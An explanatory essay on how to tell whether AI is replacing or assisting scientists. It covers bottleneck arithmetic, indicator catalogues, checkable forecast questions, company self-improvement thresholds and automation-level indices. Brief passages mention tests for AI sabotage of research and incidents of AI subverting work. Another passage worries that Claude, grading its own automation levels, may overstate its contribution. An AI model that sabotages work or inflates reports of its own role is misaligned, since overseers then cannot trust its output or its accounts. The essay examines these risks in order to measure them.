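# How to tell whether AI is replacing scientists or assisting them

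## What it means for AI to replace or assist a scientist

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a growing share of scientific research. They write code, search for promising molecules, run computer experiments and analyse the results. Some work as agents, which use tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks with many steps by themselves. People disagree about what this will lead to. AI may assist scientists, helping them achieve more while the work still depends on them. Or it may replace them, doing research so well that removing the human researchers would reduce output little or not at all.

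The disagreement is sharpest over AI research itself, which also has the most detailed data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop about automating AI research and development (AI R&D), held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. Some observers see the use of AI inside the leading AI companies as an early stage of machines improving themselves, while others consider it about as significant as the switch from paper to spreadsheets. For science in general, *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes AI as assisting scientists, but this rests on the assumption that judgment will stay hard for AI over roughly the next ten years. Its model therefore helps explain how assistance works but isn't evidence that assistance will last.

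### Tasks, jobs and the research process

Research involves choosing a question and an idea to pursue, designing a study, building the software or apparatus, running the experiment, analysing the results and communicating them. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives a similar list, based on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen put coding and debugging under design, but they deserve their own category because the CSET workshop found coding to be one of the areas where AI helped most. Owen found that high-level planning takes relatively little of a researcher's time, yet a project's productivity depends on it.

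Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also distinguishes deciding from doing in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The sessions were interactive, with a person present by design, so the sample excludes agents that work unattended.

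AI might take over a task, a job or the whole research process. A task is one piece of work with a recognisable end, such as fixing a bug. A job is the set of tasks one person is responsible for, including noticing what needs doing next. The research process is all the work that turns an open question into an established result, usually spread across many jobs.

In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on work that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to people. The best models scored 65% on average. If somebody has to find and fix what is missing from each piece of work, the job still exists and may take nearly as long as before, so a 65% score on these tasks does not mean that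 Epoch could do without two thirds of its staff.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested AI models on something closer to the whole research process. The models had to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's performance gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These are early results for a single target method, so the 15% is a rough guide at best. Still, a model that does well on parts of research can evidently do poorly on a whole project.

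Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, proposed a criterion for the process as a whole: if the leading AI company fired all its technical staff, would its progress slow by less than 25%? Cotra observes that in every major sector of the economy so far, removing all the people would have stopped all output. Farms have far more machinery than they had a thousand years ago, but it would all stand idle without people.

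### Substitutes and complements

Economists call replacement substitution and assistance complementarity. AI is a substitute for human researchers if improving it makes one more researcher worth less, and a complement if improving it makes one more researcher worth more. If output Y depends on the amount of human research H and the quality of AI, A, then ∂²Y/∂H∂A is negative for substitutes and positive for complements.

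Whether AI replaces or assists a scientist can depend on whether one looks at a single task or the whole job. Owen notes in a review of the economics that technology automates tasks rather than occupations. It can automate a task fully, which substitutes for labour, or partially, which complements labour by making workers more productive. An AI system that writes all of a laboratory's code replaces people at coding. The same system may complement the person who decides what the code should test, because each good decision now leads to a result sooner. Anthropic's coding data fit this pattern, since Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject. Reports that AI has replaced people at coding and that it has made researchers more valuable may therefore both be right.

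### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the part of the research process that has not sped up and so limits the whole. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, puts numbers on the effect:

S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Here *a* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by the time it took before AI; *s* is the speedup on that share; and *S* is the speedup of the whole. If a project used to take one unit of time, the part that AI doesn't speed up still takes 1 − *a*, and the rest shrinks from *a* to *a*/*s*. The project now takes (1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*, so *S*, the old time divided by the new, is 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*).

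If AI does half of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time. It runs about 1.8 times as fast, and the human half takes up 91% of the remaining time. If AI instead speeds up 95% of the work tenfold, the project takes 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 of the old time and runs about 6.9 times as fast. AI's part then takes up about two thirds of the remaining time. People still limit the pace, because the project can't finish without their 5% and, however fast AI gets, can't run more than 1/0.05 = 20 times as fast as before.

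We can answer the economists' question with the same arithmetic. We assume that doubling the staff halves the time people need for the work they still do, and we measure output as a multiple of what the original staff would produce without AI.

| Share of work sped up (a) | Speedup with s = 10 | Ceiling with unlimited s | Extra output from doubling the staff, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
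| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.85 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 20 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 10 | none | 0 |

As AI takes over more of the work, extra researchers first become more valuable, up to about twice their value without AI. When AI does 95% of the work, they are still worth more than they were without it, but their value collapses over the last few percent. A long rise in the value of human researchers can therefore still end in replacement, so neither side of the debate can safely extrapolate from partial automation.

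Agrawal and colleagues cite a related result by the economist Chad Jones, in which infinitely fast AI that automated all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%. The formula gives the same increase, since S is 1.5 when a = 1/3 and s is unlimited.

This sketch weighs work by time, which undervalues the planning that Owen's interviewees thought important. It also assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. In practice, people whom AI frees from coding can move to the remaining work, if extra people help there. Or they may find that progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, which the CSET workshop called the "expanding pie". Limited computing power also delays experiments, so the bottleneck may not be human labor.

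For science in general, Agrawal and colleagues instead calculate productivity by multiplying four terms, one each for generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing, so a tenfold gain in any one term raises overall productivity tenfold. Adding up the time each stage takes makes sense when stages delay each other, while multiplying makes sense when they improve each other's quality, as when a better question makes every later experiment more valuable. Real research has some of both, which is one reason people who agree on what AI can do disagree on how much it will speed up research.

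### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator of replacement is something observable that should differ depending on whether AI is replacing researchers or assisting them. By Bayes's rule, an observation multiplies the odds of replacement against assistance by the ratio of its probability under replacement to its probability under assistance. If the observation is 90% likely under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however impressive the observation looks.

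AI can be widely used whether it is replacing scientists or assisting them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. A company could reach that figure by replacing staff with agents or by having each employee steer half a dozen agents.

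Their more informative finding is that human attention had become the bottleneck on the agents' output. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If AI had replaced these people, output would not depend on their attention. The finding therefore suggests that AI was assisting people at this one company in 2026, unless the reading was a safety precaution that the company could drop without losing output.

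### Leading and lagging indicators

Leading indicators appear before replacement and lagging indicators after it. Test scores are a leading indicator because an AI system must be able to do a task before anyone can sensibly hand it over. A falling headcount is a lagging indicator, and Toner and colleagues warn that AI could sideline employees before a company changes whom it hires and fires.

Leading indicators currently show rapid progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November 2026 that public models were rapidly improving at the abilities that matter for AI R&D, and that these abilities were getting harder to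 measure. It is less certain what such scores imply for research in practice. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that the scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how far off it is, because real research has vaguer goals and messier feedback than tests do. Lagging indicators avoid that problem, but by the time they change, it may be largely too late to respond.

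Chan and colleagues point out that AI could do nearly all of AI R&D while progress is still limited by how quickly people set the research direction. Automating that last activity would barely change most measures of automation, but it could speed up progress dramatically. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, raising its share of the work by five percentage points, from 95% to 100%, increases the overall speedup from about 17 times to 100 times.

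### Two catalogues of indicators

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers to track. The metrics fall into four groups by method of data collection: five are experimental, two come from surveys, three are operational (from monitoring daily work) and four are organisational. Four of the 14 concern only how well people oversee AI: tests of whether oversight catches sabotage, evaluations of misaligned behaviour, counts of defects in AI's output, and counts of incidents in which AI subverted real work. The other ten relate to the extent of automation.

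| Group | Metric | Sign of more automation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI scores on AI R&D tests | Higher scores | Tests are tidier than research, and answers leak into training data |
| Experimental | AI alone, people alone, and people with AI on the same tasks | AI alone does best | Results depend on the tasks and on the people's skill |
| Experimental | Compute efficiency: the yearly fall in computing needed for a fixed score | A faster fall | Better data or larger training runs have the same effect |
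| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | Larger reported gains | People misjudge their own gains |
| Survey | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff adopt AI's recommendations with little change | Staff may play down AI's part |
| Operational | Researchers' use of time, from tracking software | Less time on research tasks, more on directing and checking AI | Company priorities also shift time |
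| Organisational | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Fewer researchers, wider gaps between them | Funding and labour markets matter too, and numbers may rise first |
| Organisational | Distribution of computing power | A larger share for AI used inside the company | Market demand and efficiency gains also shift it |
| Organisational | Computing costs as a share of R&D spending | A rising share | Bigger training runs and chip prices also raise it |
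| Organisational | Lists of what AI may do without approval | More significant actions on the list | Practice can differ from the written rules |

Automation rises whether AI is assisting scientists or replacing them, so most of these metrics cannot distinguish the two. Productivity, spending on computing and time spent directing AI would all rise even in a laboratory whose researchers remained essential. Comparing teams of people and AI with AI alone comes closest to a real test. If the teams do no better on tasks that resemble real research, the people are adding nothing. Permission lists and high-stakes decisions are the next most informative metrics because they cover decision-making, which people have so far kept. Compute efficiency is the weakest of the ten. Chan and colleagues mark it as a sign of automation in their summary table but leave it out of their list of metrics for the extent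 of automation. That omission is easy to defend because many other things improve efficiency.

The CSET workshop's indicators fall into three categories. The first is broad capabilities: completing long tasks, handling "messy" tasks with vague instructions or unclear success criteria, and learning new facts and skills on the fly. The second is benchmarks for AI R&D, ordered from engineering through running experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the two highest levels, and they caution that evidence of progress there may not arrive until shortly before full automation. The third is signs from inside AI companies, such as spending, employment, the size of the tasks staff delegate to AI, and the gap between a company's internal and public models. Toner and colleagues treat the capability measures and benchmarks as potentially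 leading indicators and the company data as potentially lagging ones.

The two catalogues share many indicators but rank them differently. Chan and colleagues recommend headcount, the distribution of computing power and the computing share of spending as relatively straightforward ways for companies to track the extent of automation. Toner and colleagues also list spending and employment, but mark neither as especially valuable or especially easy to collect. They favour the size and sophistication of delegated tasks, measurements of research progress and researchers' own impressions. Their list omits a comparison of AI alone with mixed teams, which is an important gap for anyone asking about replacement. Unlike Chan and colleagues, they include whether researchers keep having to take on new types of hard-to-automate work, which would be evidence of the expanding pie and so of assistance.

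Neither group set out to distinguish replacement from assistance. Toner and colleagues say that, short of full automation, they do not cleanly separate the two, because people and AI mix their contributions in complicated ways. The data is also hard to get, because companies hold most of it and choose what to release. Anthropic has begun to publish some, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much AI R&D the company's AI performs.

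Better data may not settle the argument. The workshop's participants tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off, and each camp's assumptions let it explain away contrary evidence. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could see a limit on general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could see poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. When AI automated more tasks, those who expected fast progress took it as support for their view, and the sceptics replied that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check. An indicator can change people's minds only if they have committed beforehand to what they would expect to see under each hypothesis.

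## Stating a claim of replacement so that it can be checked

The claim that "AI will replace scientists by 2030" is compatible with almost any outcome. If biology departments are still full in 2031, someone who made the claim can say that it was about programmers at AI companies, or that AI could have replaced the biologists but universities were slow to change. Likewise, as long as one person somewhere signs off on an AI system's results, sceptics can say that the system is only assisting.

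Definitions also shift forecasts by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost everything) was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

### The parts of a checkable claim

Anyone who wants to make the claim checkable has to specify eight things.

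| Part | What is unclear in "AI will replace scientists by 2030" |
|---|---|
| Researchers | All scientists, one field, or the staff of one company |
| Work | Single tasks, whole jobs, or everything from the question to the established result |
| Quality | As good as a typical researcher, or as good as the best |
| Human role | Whether people may still set goals, correct mistakes, approve plans or handle equipment |
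| Cost | Whether AI counts if it costs more than the people |
| Date | The start or the end of 2030, and whether AI must be doing the work by then or only able to do it |
| Data | Company records, public statistics or a special trial |
| Judge | The developer, the forecaster or an outside panel |

The human role needs the most care to specify. A checkable claim lists what people may do and counts anything else they do as help. People may stay in a research process because AI needs their judgement, or only because a law or company policy requires it, and output depends on them only in the first case. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists among the company's goals building an automated AI researcher and finding ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". If the company manages both, people will be in the loop whether or not the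 research needs them, so their presence won't be evidence that AI is assisting rather than replacing them.

Whether a claim of replacement comes true can also depend on its cost limit. An AI system that matches a chemist's work at twenty times the chemist's salary won't replace many chemists, but it would satisfy a claim that had no cost limit. A forecaster should also say whether the claim's date is for what will happen or for what would happen without new restrictions, since a government might restrict AI research in 2028, for example.

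### The Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's main milestone for coding is the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places this milestone at the point where a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This specifies the workers and the type of work, but not what data would show that the milestone had been reached or who would judge it.

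Nobody can directly observe whether a company would rather give up its engineers or its AI, because no company has to choose. A company that has both will keep both as long as each is worth more than it costs. Its executives could say which they would give up, but they wouldn't have to act on their answer. A layoff wouldn't show the preference either, since companies also cut staff when money is short.

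A company that would rather lose its engineers than its AI can still keep all its engineers. Suppose that engineers and AI together produce 100 units of software a month, that AI alone would produce 40, and that the engineers alone would produce 30. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, but laying them off would cut its output by 60%, so it keeps them.

The Automated Coder requires V(AI) > V(people), where V is the value of what each produces alone. Replacement requires the much stronger condition that V(AI) is close to V(people and AI together). Cotra's criterion uses this stronger condition, since it measures how much progress would slow if a company that already used AI lost its technical staff. With the same 25% limit, AI alone would have to produce more than 75 units in the example.

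The project's December 2025 model gives another version of the milestone. Its main text describes an Automated Coder as replacing a project's entire coding staff, but a footnote gives a weaker condition that a modeller can calculate with. The AI, working alone in the company as it was in December 2025 and using only 5% of the company's computing power, would have to be as productive as the human coders would be without any AI. This condition is weaker because coders in 2025 already had AI to help them.

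Both limits in the footnote are useful. Without the 5% limit, a system could qualify by using every chip the company owned, leaving none for experiments. Tying the comparison to December 2025 keeps the target fixed as the work changes.

The project had previously used a far more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. It had to match a company with 30 times as many coders, all as good as the company's best one and working 30 times as fast. People could reasonably describe either milestone as "AI automates coding", so a forecast date means little without the definition.

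### Its successors

The later milestones go beyond coding. Several depend on "research taste", the project's term for skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Fully automate AI R&D, with research taste as good as if every human researcher matched the best one |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the project's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
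| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the Superhuman AI Researcher as making all human researchers obsolete, which would count as replacement in AI research. The claim is hard to check because it involves research taste as well as coding. Running a program shows whether it works, but it may take months of experiments to tell whether an AI has good research taste, and there is no standard way to score it.

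The milestone for matching top experts has a more concrete test. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It needn't do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of these jobs with half of the country's AI computing power.

This test is about general ability, and AI could pass it without replacing scientists. It covers only remote jobs, so scientists who work at a laboratory bench could remain essential. The 5% of remote jobs it leaves out could also include every researcher who works remotely.

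### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies publish thresholds for automated research to help decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold that the company's models can reach in either of two ways. One is if they can "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A company has little financial reason to replace its staff with AI that costs five times as much, so a model could reach this threshold well before anyone lost a job.

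The other way is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at least twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and also twice as fast as the fastest it has seen over three or more generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is largely responsible. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which together make a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9²). Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

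OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its impact, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI R&D. Either of two indicators is enough for "Critical". The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement (such as from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

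In the example with ninefold yearly progress, a fivefold rate would mean a 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, gain in one year. OpenAI therefore requires a far greater acceleration than Anthropic, although they measure from different starting points.

People could still be essential at either speed. Suppose that AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old pace. By Amdahl's law, the whole runs 1/(0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 5.3 times as fast, and people's part takes up more than half of the new total time. If progress speeds up as much as the work does, a company in this position would meet OpenAI's definition of fully automated AI R&D while still needing its human researchers. A doubling would require less automation, since speeding up 60% of the work tenfold makes the whole about 2.2 times as fast.

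| Threshold | Cost limit | Who decides | Could people still be essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 5% of computing power, in the 2025 version | Nobody named | Yes |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | None given | Nobody named | No |
| Full substitution for research staff | Within a factor of five | The company | No, for the research itself |
| Doubled rate of progress | None | The company | Yes |
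| "High" self-improvement | None | The company | Yes |
| "Critical", superhuman agent | None | The company | Depends on what "superhuman" means |
| "Critical", fivefold speed | None | The company | Yes |

These differences explain why announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI can seem to conflict. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5 model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and in September it judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be well below their capability. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement, the first model with that rating that it had released outside the company. High describes a good assistant, so reaching it is evidence that AI gives researchers a lot of help, which is consistent with both of Anthropic's findings. It doesn't show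 that OpenAI was much closer to replacing its researchers.

The companies also judge their own models against these thresholds. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, executives approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports at this level, but it decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold.

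*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines "superhuman research-scientist", the term used in its threshold. AI already beats people at some narrow parts of research, so without a definition the company could declare the threshold met today or put off doing so indefinitely. The essay argues that independent bodies should make these decisions, because AI companies have a strong commercial interest in continuing development. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside organisations had evaluated its biological and cyber capabilities, but nobody outside the company had evaluated it for self-improvement.

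Forecasters who use these thresholds should name a dated version, because the meaning of a question such as "Will a model reach Critical by 2030?" could change before it is resolved. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 alone. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

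### A question about tasks

The vague claim that AI is replacing scientists can be split into three questions, about tasks, jobs and the research process. People can argue about the exact numbers in these questions, but they have to agree on them before seeing the results.

> By 31 December 2030, will an AI system working alone do at least half of a random sample of scientists' tasks as well as the scientists did?

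- An outside organiser with no financial ties to an AI developer draws 200 tasks at random from the recent work diaries of at least 50 scientists. A quarter of the tasks come from each of machine learning, mathematics, chemistry and biology, and each took its scientist between four hours and two weeks.
- The AI starts with the files and instructions that the scientist had. Technicians may carry out its instructions at the bench, but nobody may advise it, and it submits one result per task.
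- The AI's costs may not exceed the scientist's pay and expenses for the task.
- Two specialists compare each pair of results without knowing which is the AI's. It passes if both consider its result at least as good.
- The organiser publishes the rules beforehand and all the scores afterwards. The answer is yes if the AI passes at least 100 of the 200 tasks in one trial.

Dropping tasks from the sample can change the answer. An organiser will be tempted to drop tasks that are hard to turn into a test, such as finding out why a cell culture keeps dying or settling a disagreement with a collaborator, and these may be the tasks that AI does worst. If 80 of 200 tasks are dropped and the AI passes 72 of the remaining 120, it scores 60% and the answer is yes. Counting every task in the original sample prevents this. The AI then scores 72 out of 200, or 36%, and the answer is no.

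This rule may understate what the AI can do, because it might have completed some of the missing tasks. To address this, the organiser can publish both scores, as long as the question specifies which one counts.

### A question about jobs

> Will any AI company that had at least 500 researchers at the start of 2027 use less than a tenth as much human research time in the last quarter of 2030, without its progress having slowed?

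- An independent auditor adds up the hours that people spend choosing, designing, carrying out, directing or checking research. The auditor compares the first quarter of 2027 with the last quarter of 2030.
- The company's best model must gain at least as many points in 2030 as in 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The company's computing power must not have grown faster in 2030 than in 2026.
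- The AI agents that do the former staff's work may cost no more than the pay the company saves.
- The auditor uses payroll, contractor and computing records. If no eligible company opens its records, the question is void.

The auditor counts hours of research work, whatever the worker's title and whoever the employer. Counting people with "researcher" in their job title would be simpler, but a company could then cut its count by 90% by renaming its researchers "agent supervisors" or moving them to a contractor, even if they all kept doing the same work.

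The condition on progress excludes companies that shrink because they run out of money. More chips can speed up progress by themselves, which could hide the loss of good researchers, so the claim also limits computing power.

The rule for missing data is as important as the threshold. If the answer were recorded as "no" because companies kept their records private, it would falsely look like evidence that AI was only assisting.

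A clear yes would mean that AI had taken over nine tenths of the human work at one company, but the remaining tenth might still be indispensable.

### A question about the research process

Cotra's criterion covers that last tenth, but no company is likely to fire its whole technical staff to apply it. A smaller trial can make the same comparison.

> By 31 December 2030, will year-long research programmes run by AI alone achieve at least 75% as much as programmes in which researchers use the same AI?

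- An outside organiser chooses 64 research goals from several sciences and starts two programmes for each. Both have the same AI and the same total budget. One has four experienced researchers, and the other spends their pay on more computing power.
- In the programmes without researchers, people may do only two things. Technicians may follow the AI's instructions for physical work, and a safety officer may stop a programme.
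- Specialists score each programme's progress towards its goal without knowing which kind it was, by a scheme that the organiser published before the start.
- For each goal, the organiser divides the AI-only score by the score of the programme with researchers. The answer is yes if the average is at least 0.75.
- If nobody completes such a trial by the deadline, the question is void.

A safety officer who rejects one plan after another until a sensible one arrives is giving the AI research advice, even without writing any of it. The trial would then credit the AI with the officer's judgement. The officer's only power is therefore to stop the programme permanently, in which case the programme keeps the score it had earned by then.

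The trial needs so many goals because research results depend partly on luck. Suppose the ratio for a single goal typically varies by 0.4 around the true average. With 16 goals, the standard error of the average is 0.4/√16 = 0.1, and an AI system whose true ratio was only 0.65 would pass about one time in six. With 64 goals, the standard error falls to 0.05, and the same system would pass about one time in 40.

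The trial would be expensive, since four researchers on each of 64 goals for a year comes to 256 years of skilled work. Cutting the programmes to three months would reduce that to 64 years, but a system could then do well by working through the obvious ideas, without having to find a new direction once they ran out. The cost makes it doubtful that anyone will run the trial, so forecasters should estimate separately how likely it is to happen and what it would find.

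The organiser should also publish the average ratio itself. An AI system that achieved 70% as much as the researchers and one that achieved 10% would both get a "no", though the first would be close to replacing them.

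## Measuring how much research AI does without people

A company can estimate how much of its research AI already does without running a year-long trial, because most of the evidence is in its own records. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the tasks that make up the research.
2. Weight each task by the time a person would need for it.
3. Grade how much of each task AI does.
4. Have somebody else check a sample of the grades.
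5. Repeat the exercise every few months.

If task *i* would take a person *hᵢ* hours and has the grade *gᵢ*, the share of the work that AI does at level *L* or above is

Share(L) = (sum of *hᵢ* over tasks with *gᵢ* ≥ L) / (sum of *hᵢ* over all tasks)

The index should measure each task by the hours a person would need to do it without AI. Suppose that without AI, a team would spend 30 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else. Coding then makes up 60% of the work, even if AI does nearly all of it and leaves people only one hour. If the index used the hours people now spend, coding would make up 1 hour out of 21, or about 5%, and the index would give little weight to the tasks AI had taken over.

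Economists usually get their task lists from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the United States. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) found O\*NET's descriptions too vague for tracking AI research and provides its own list of more than sixty tasks in six groups, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. One group, for running experiments and models, includes watching training runs, maintaining computing clusters and keeping finished models available to users.

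Epoch AI split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times. Such choices affect how many hours count as led by AI. If AI leads eight hours of a ten-hour task and people do the rest, the total might be zero with the task listed as one entry, but would be eight with it listed as two.

### The six automation levels

Epoch AI grades each task from 0 to 5. Anthropic's index uses the same scale and calls the grades automation levels, or AL0 to AL5. The last column of the table illustrates the levels with one task, watching a training run for faults.

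| Level | What AI does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | Everything | An engineer watches the charts |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as they did before | The engineer asks AI what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything | AI writes a script that flags odd readings |
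| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together | AI investigates the faults that the engineer picks out |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve | AI finds a fault and prepares a fix, which the engineer approves |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing | AI keeps the run healthy overnight by itself |

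A company could reach AL4 on all its work while still depending on its researchers, or with researchers who approve everything and add nothing.

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also points out that AI might never need to do some of the listed tasks, such as writing a memo of key findings, if AI systems can pass on what they learn another way.

### Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first results of its R&D Automation Index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from a month of its AI R&D, sorted them by type, and had Claude grade how far it had automated the work. In August, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

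At least 64% of the work (90% minus 26%) is at AL3, where people still direct AI closely. The share led by Claude is therefore sensitive to where graders draw the line between AL3 and the next level. If a slightly more generous grader moved a quarter of the AL3 work up a level, that share would rise from 26% to at least 42%.

Part of the jump since February may come from the index counting only work rated AL4 or above. A model that improves steadily can move a lot of work from a high AL3 to a low AL4 within a few months, which makes the index rise suddenly. A straight-line projection, which would put Claude in the lead on all of the work by about the end of 2027, is therefore risky.

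The zero at AL5 is the most direct evidence on whether AI is replacing scientists, but it may partly reflect company rules that require a person's approval. To check this, outsiders would need the list of what AI may do without approval, one of the metrics Chan and colleagues proposed.

### Can Claude grade Claude?

The sample is large enough, since chance would shift a result of 26% by less than one percentage point in a simple random sample of 15,000 tasks. Grading errors are a bigger worry. A model might overrate its own contribution, and it probably has more information about what agents did than about what people worked out in their heads or settled in a meeting.

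If Claude wrongly promotes a share *p* of the work that belongs below AL4 and wrongly demotes a share *q* of the work that belongs there, then a true share *t* produces a measured share of

m = t(1 − q) + (1 − t)p

A measured share of 26% means a true share of 20% if both error rates are 10%, and a true share of 10% if both are 20%.

In February, the index was below 1%. If Claude had wrongly promoted 10% of the lower-level work that month, the index would have been about 10% or more, even if the true share had been zero. So if Anthropic graded both months in the same way, Claude made very few such errors in February, and a constant error rate can't explain the 26%. A rising error rate might, because by August there was probably much more work close to the line between AL3 and AL4, where grading is hardest.

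Independent graders could settle this with fairly little work by choosing 400 tasks at random, interviewing the people involved and grading the tasks without seeing Claude's grades. If they disagreed with Claude on 10% of the tasks, they would know the true rate of disagreement to within about three percentage points. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean account of the index, lists a check of the grading model by third parties or another company's model among the requirements for outside verification. Such a check should be possible, because Anthropic has said that it will bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal data.

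### A task list from a single month

The other weakness is that Anthropic drew its task list from one month, while the work keeps changing. In the following example, five tasks would take people 100 hours in total.

| Task | Hours | Level at the start | Level six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 35 | AL4 | AL4 |
| Watching training runs | 15 | AL4 | AL4 |
| Analysing results | 20 | AL3 | AL4 |
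| Designing experiments | 20 | AL3 | AL3 |
| Choosing what to study | 10 | AL1 | AL1 |

On the original list of tasks, AI leads 50 of the 100 hours of work at the start and 70 six months later. But the team now runs far more experiments, so people spend 30 hours checking what agents have produced and 20 hours writing instructions for them, with little help from AI. When these new tasks are included, AI leads 70 of 150 hours. Its share has therefore fallen from 50% to 47%, even though it has taken over another task and still leads all the tasks it led before.

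Both figures are correct. The first is the share of the old work that AI now leads, and the second is the share of the current work that it leads. A company should publish both, because the gap between them would measure the CSET workshop's "expanding pie". If the gap persists, that suggests AI is assisting scientists, but if it closes because AI soon leads the new tasks too, that suggests AI is replacing them.

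New tasks can also push the share up. Agents are cheap enough to use for charts, tests and trial analyses that nobody would have paid a person to make. If the agents in the example added 100 hours' worth of these, AI would lead 170 of 250 hours, or 68%, without taking over any more of the work people used to do. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly objected to measuring the fraction of work done by AI, because having AI changes what work a company does.

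### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published data on a narrower question, how often coding agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes the basic method, in which an AI classifier sorts the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

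OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* followed in November with success rates for agents that had no help along the way.

| Time a person would need | Success without intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

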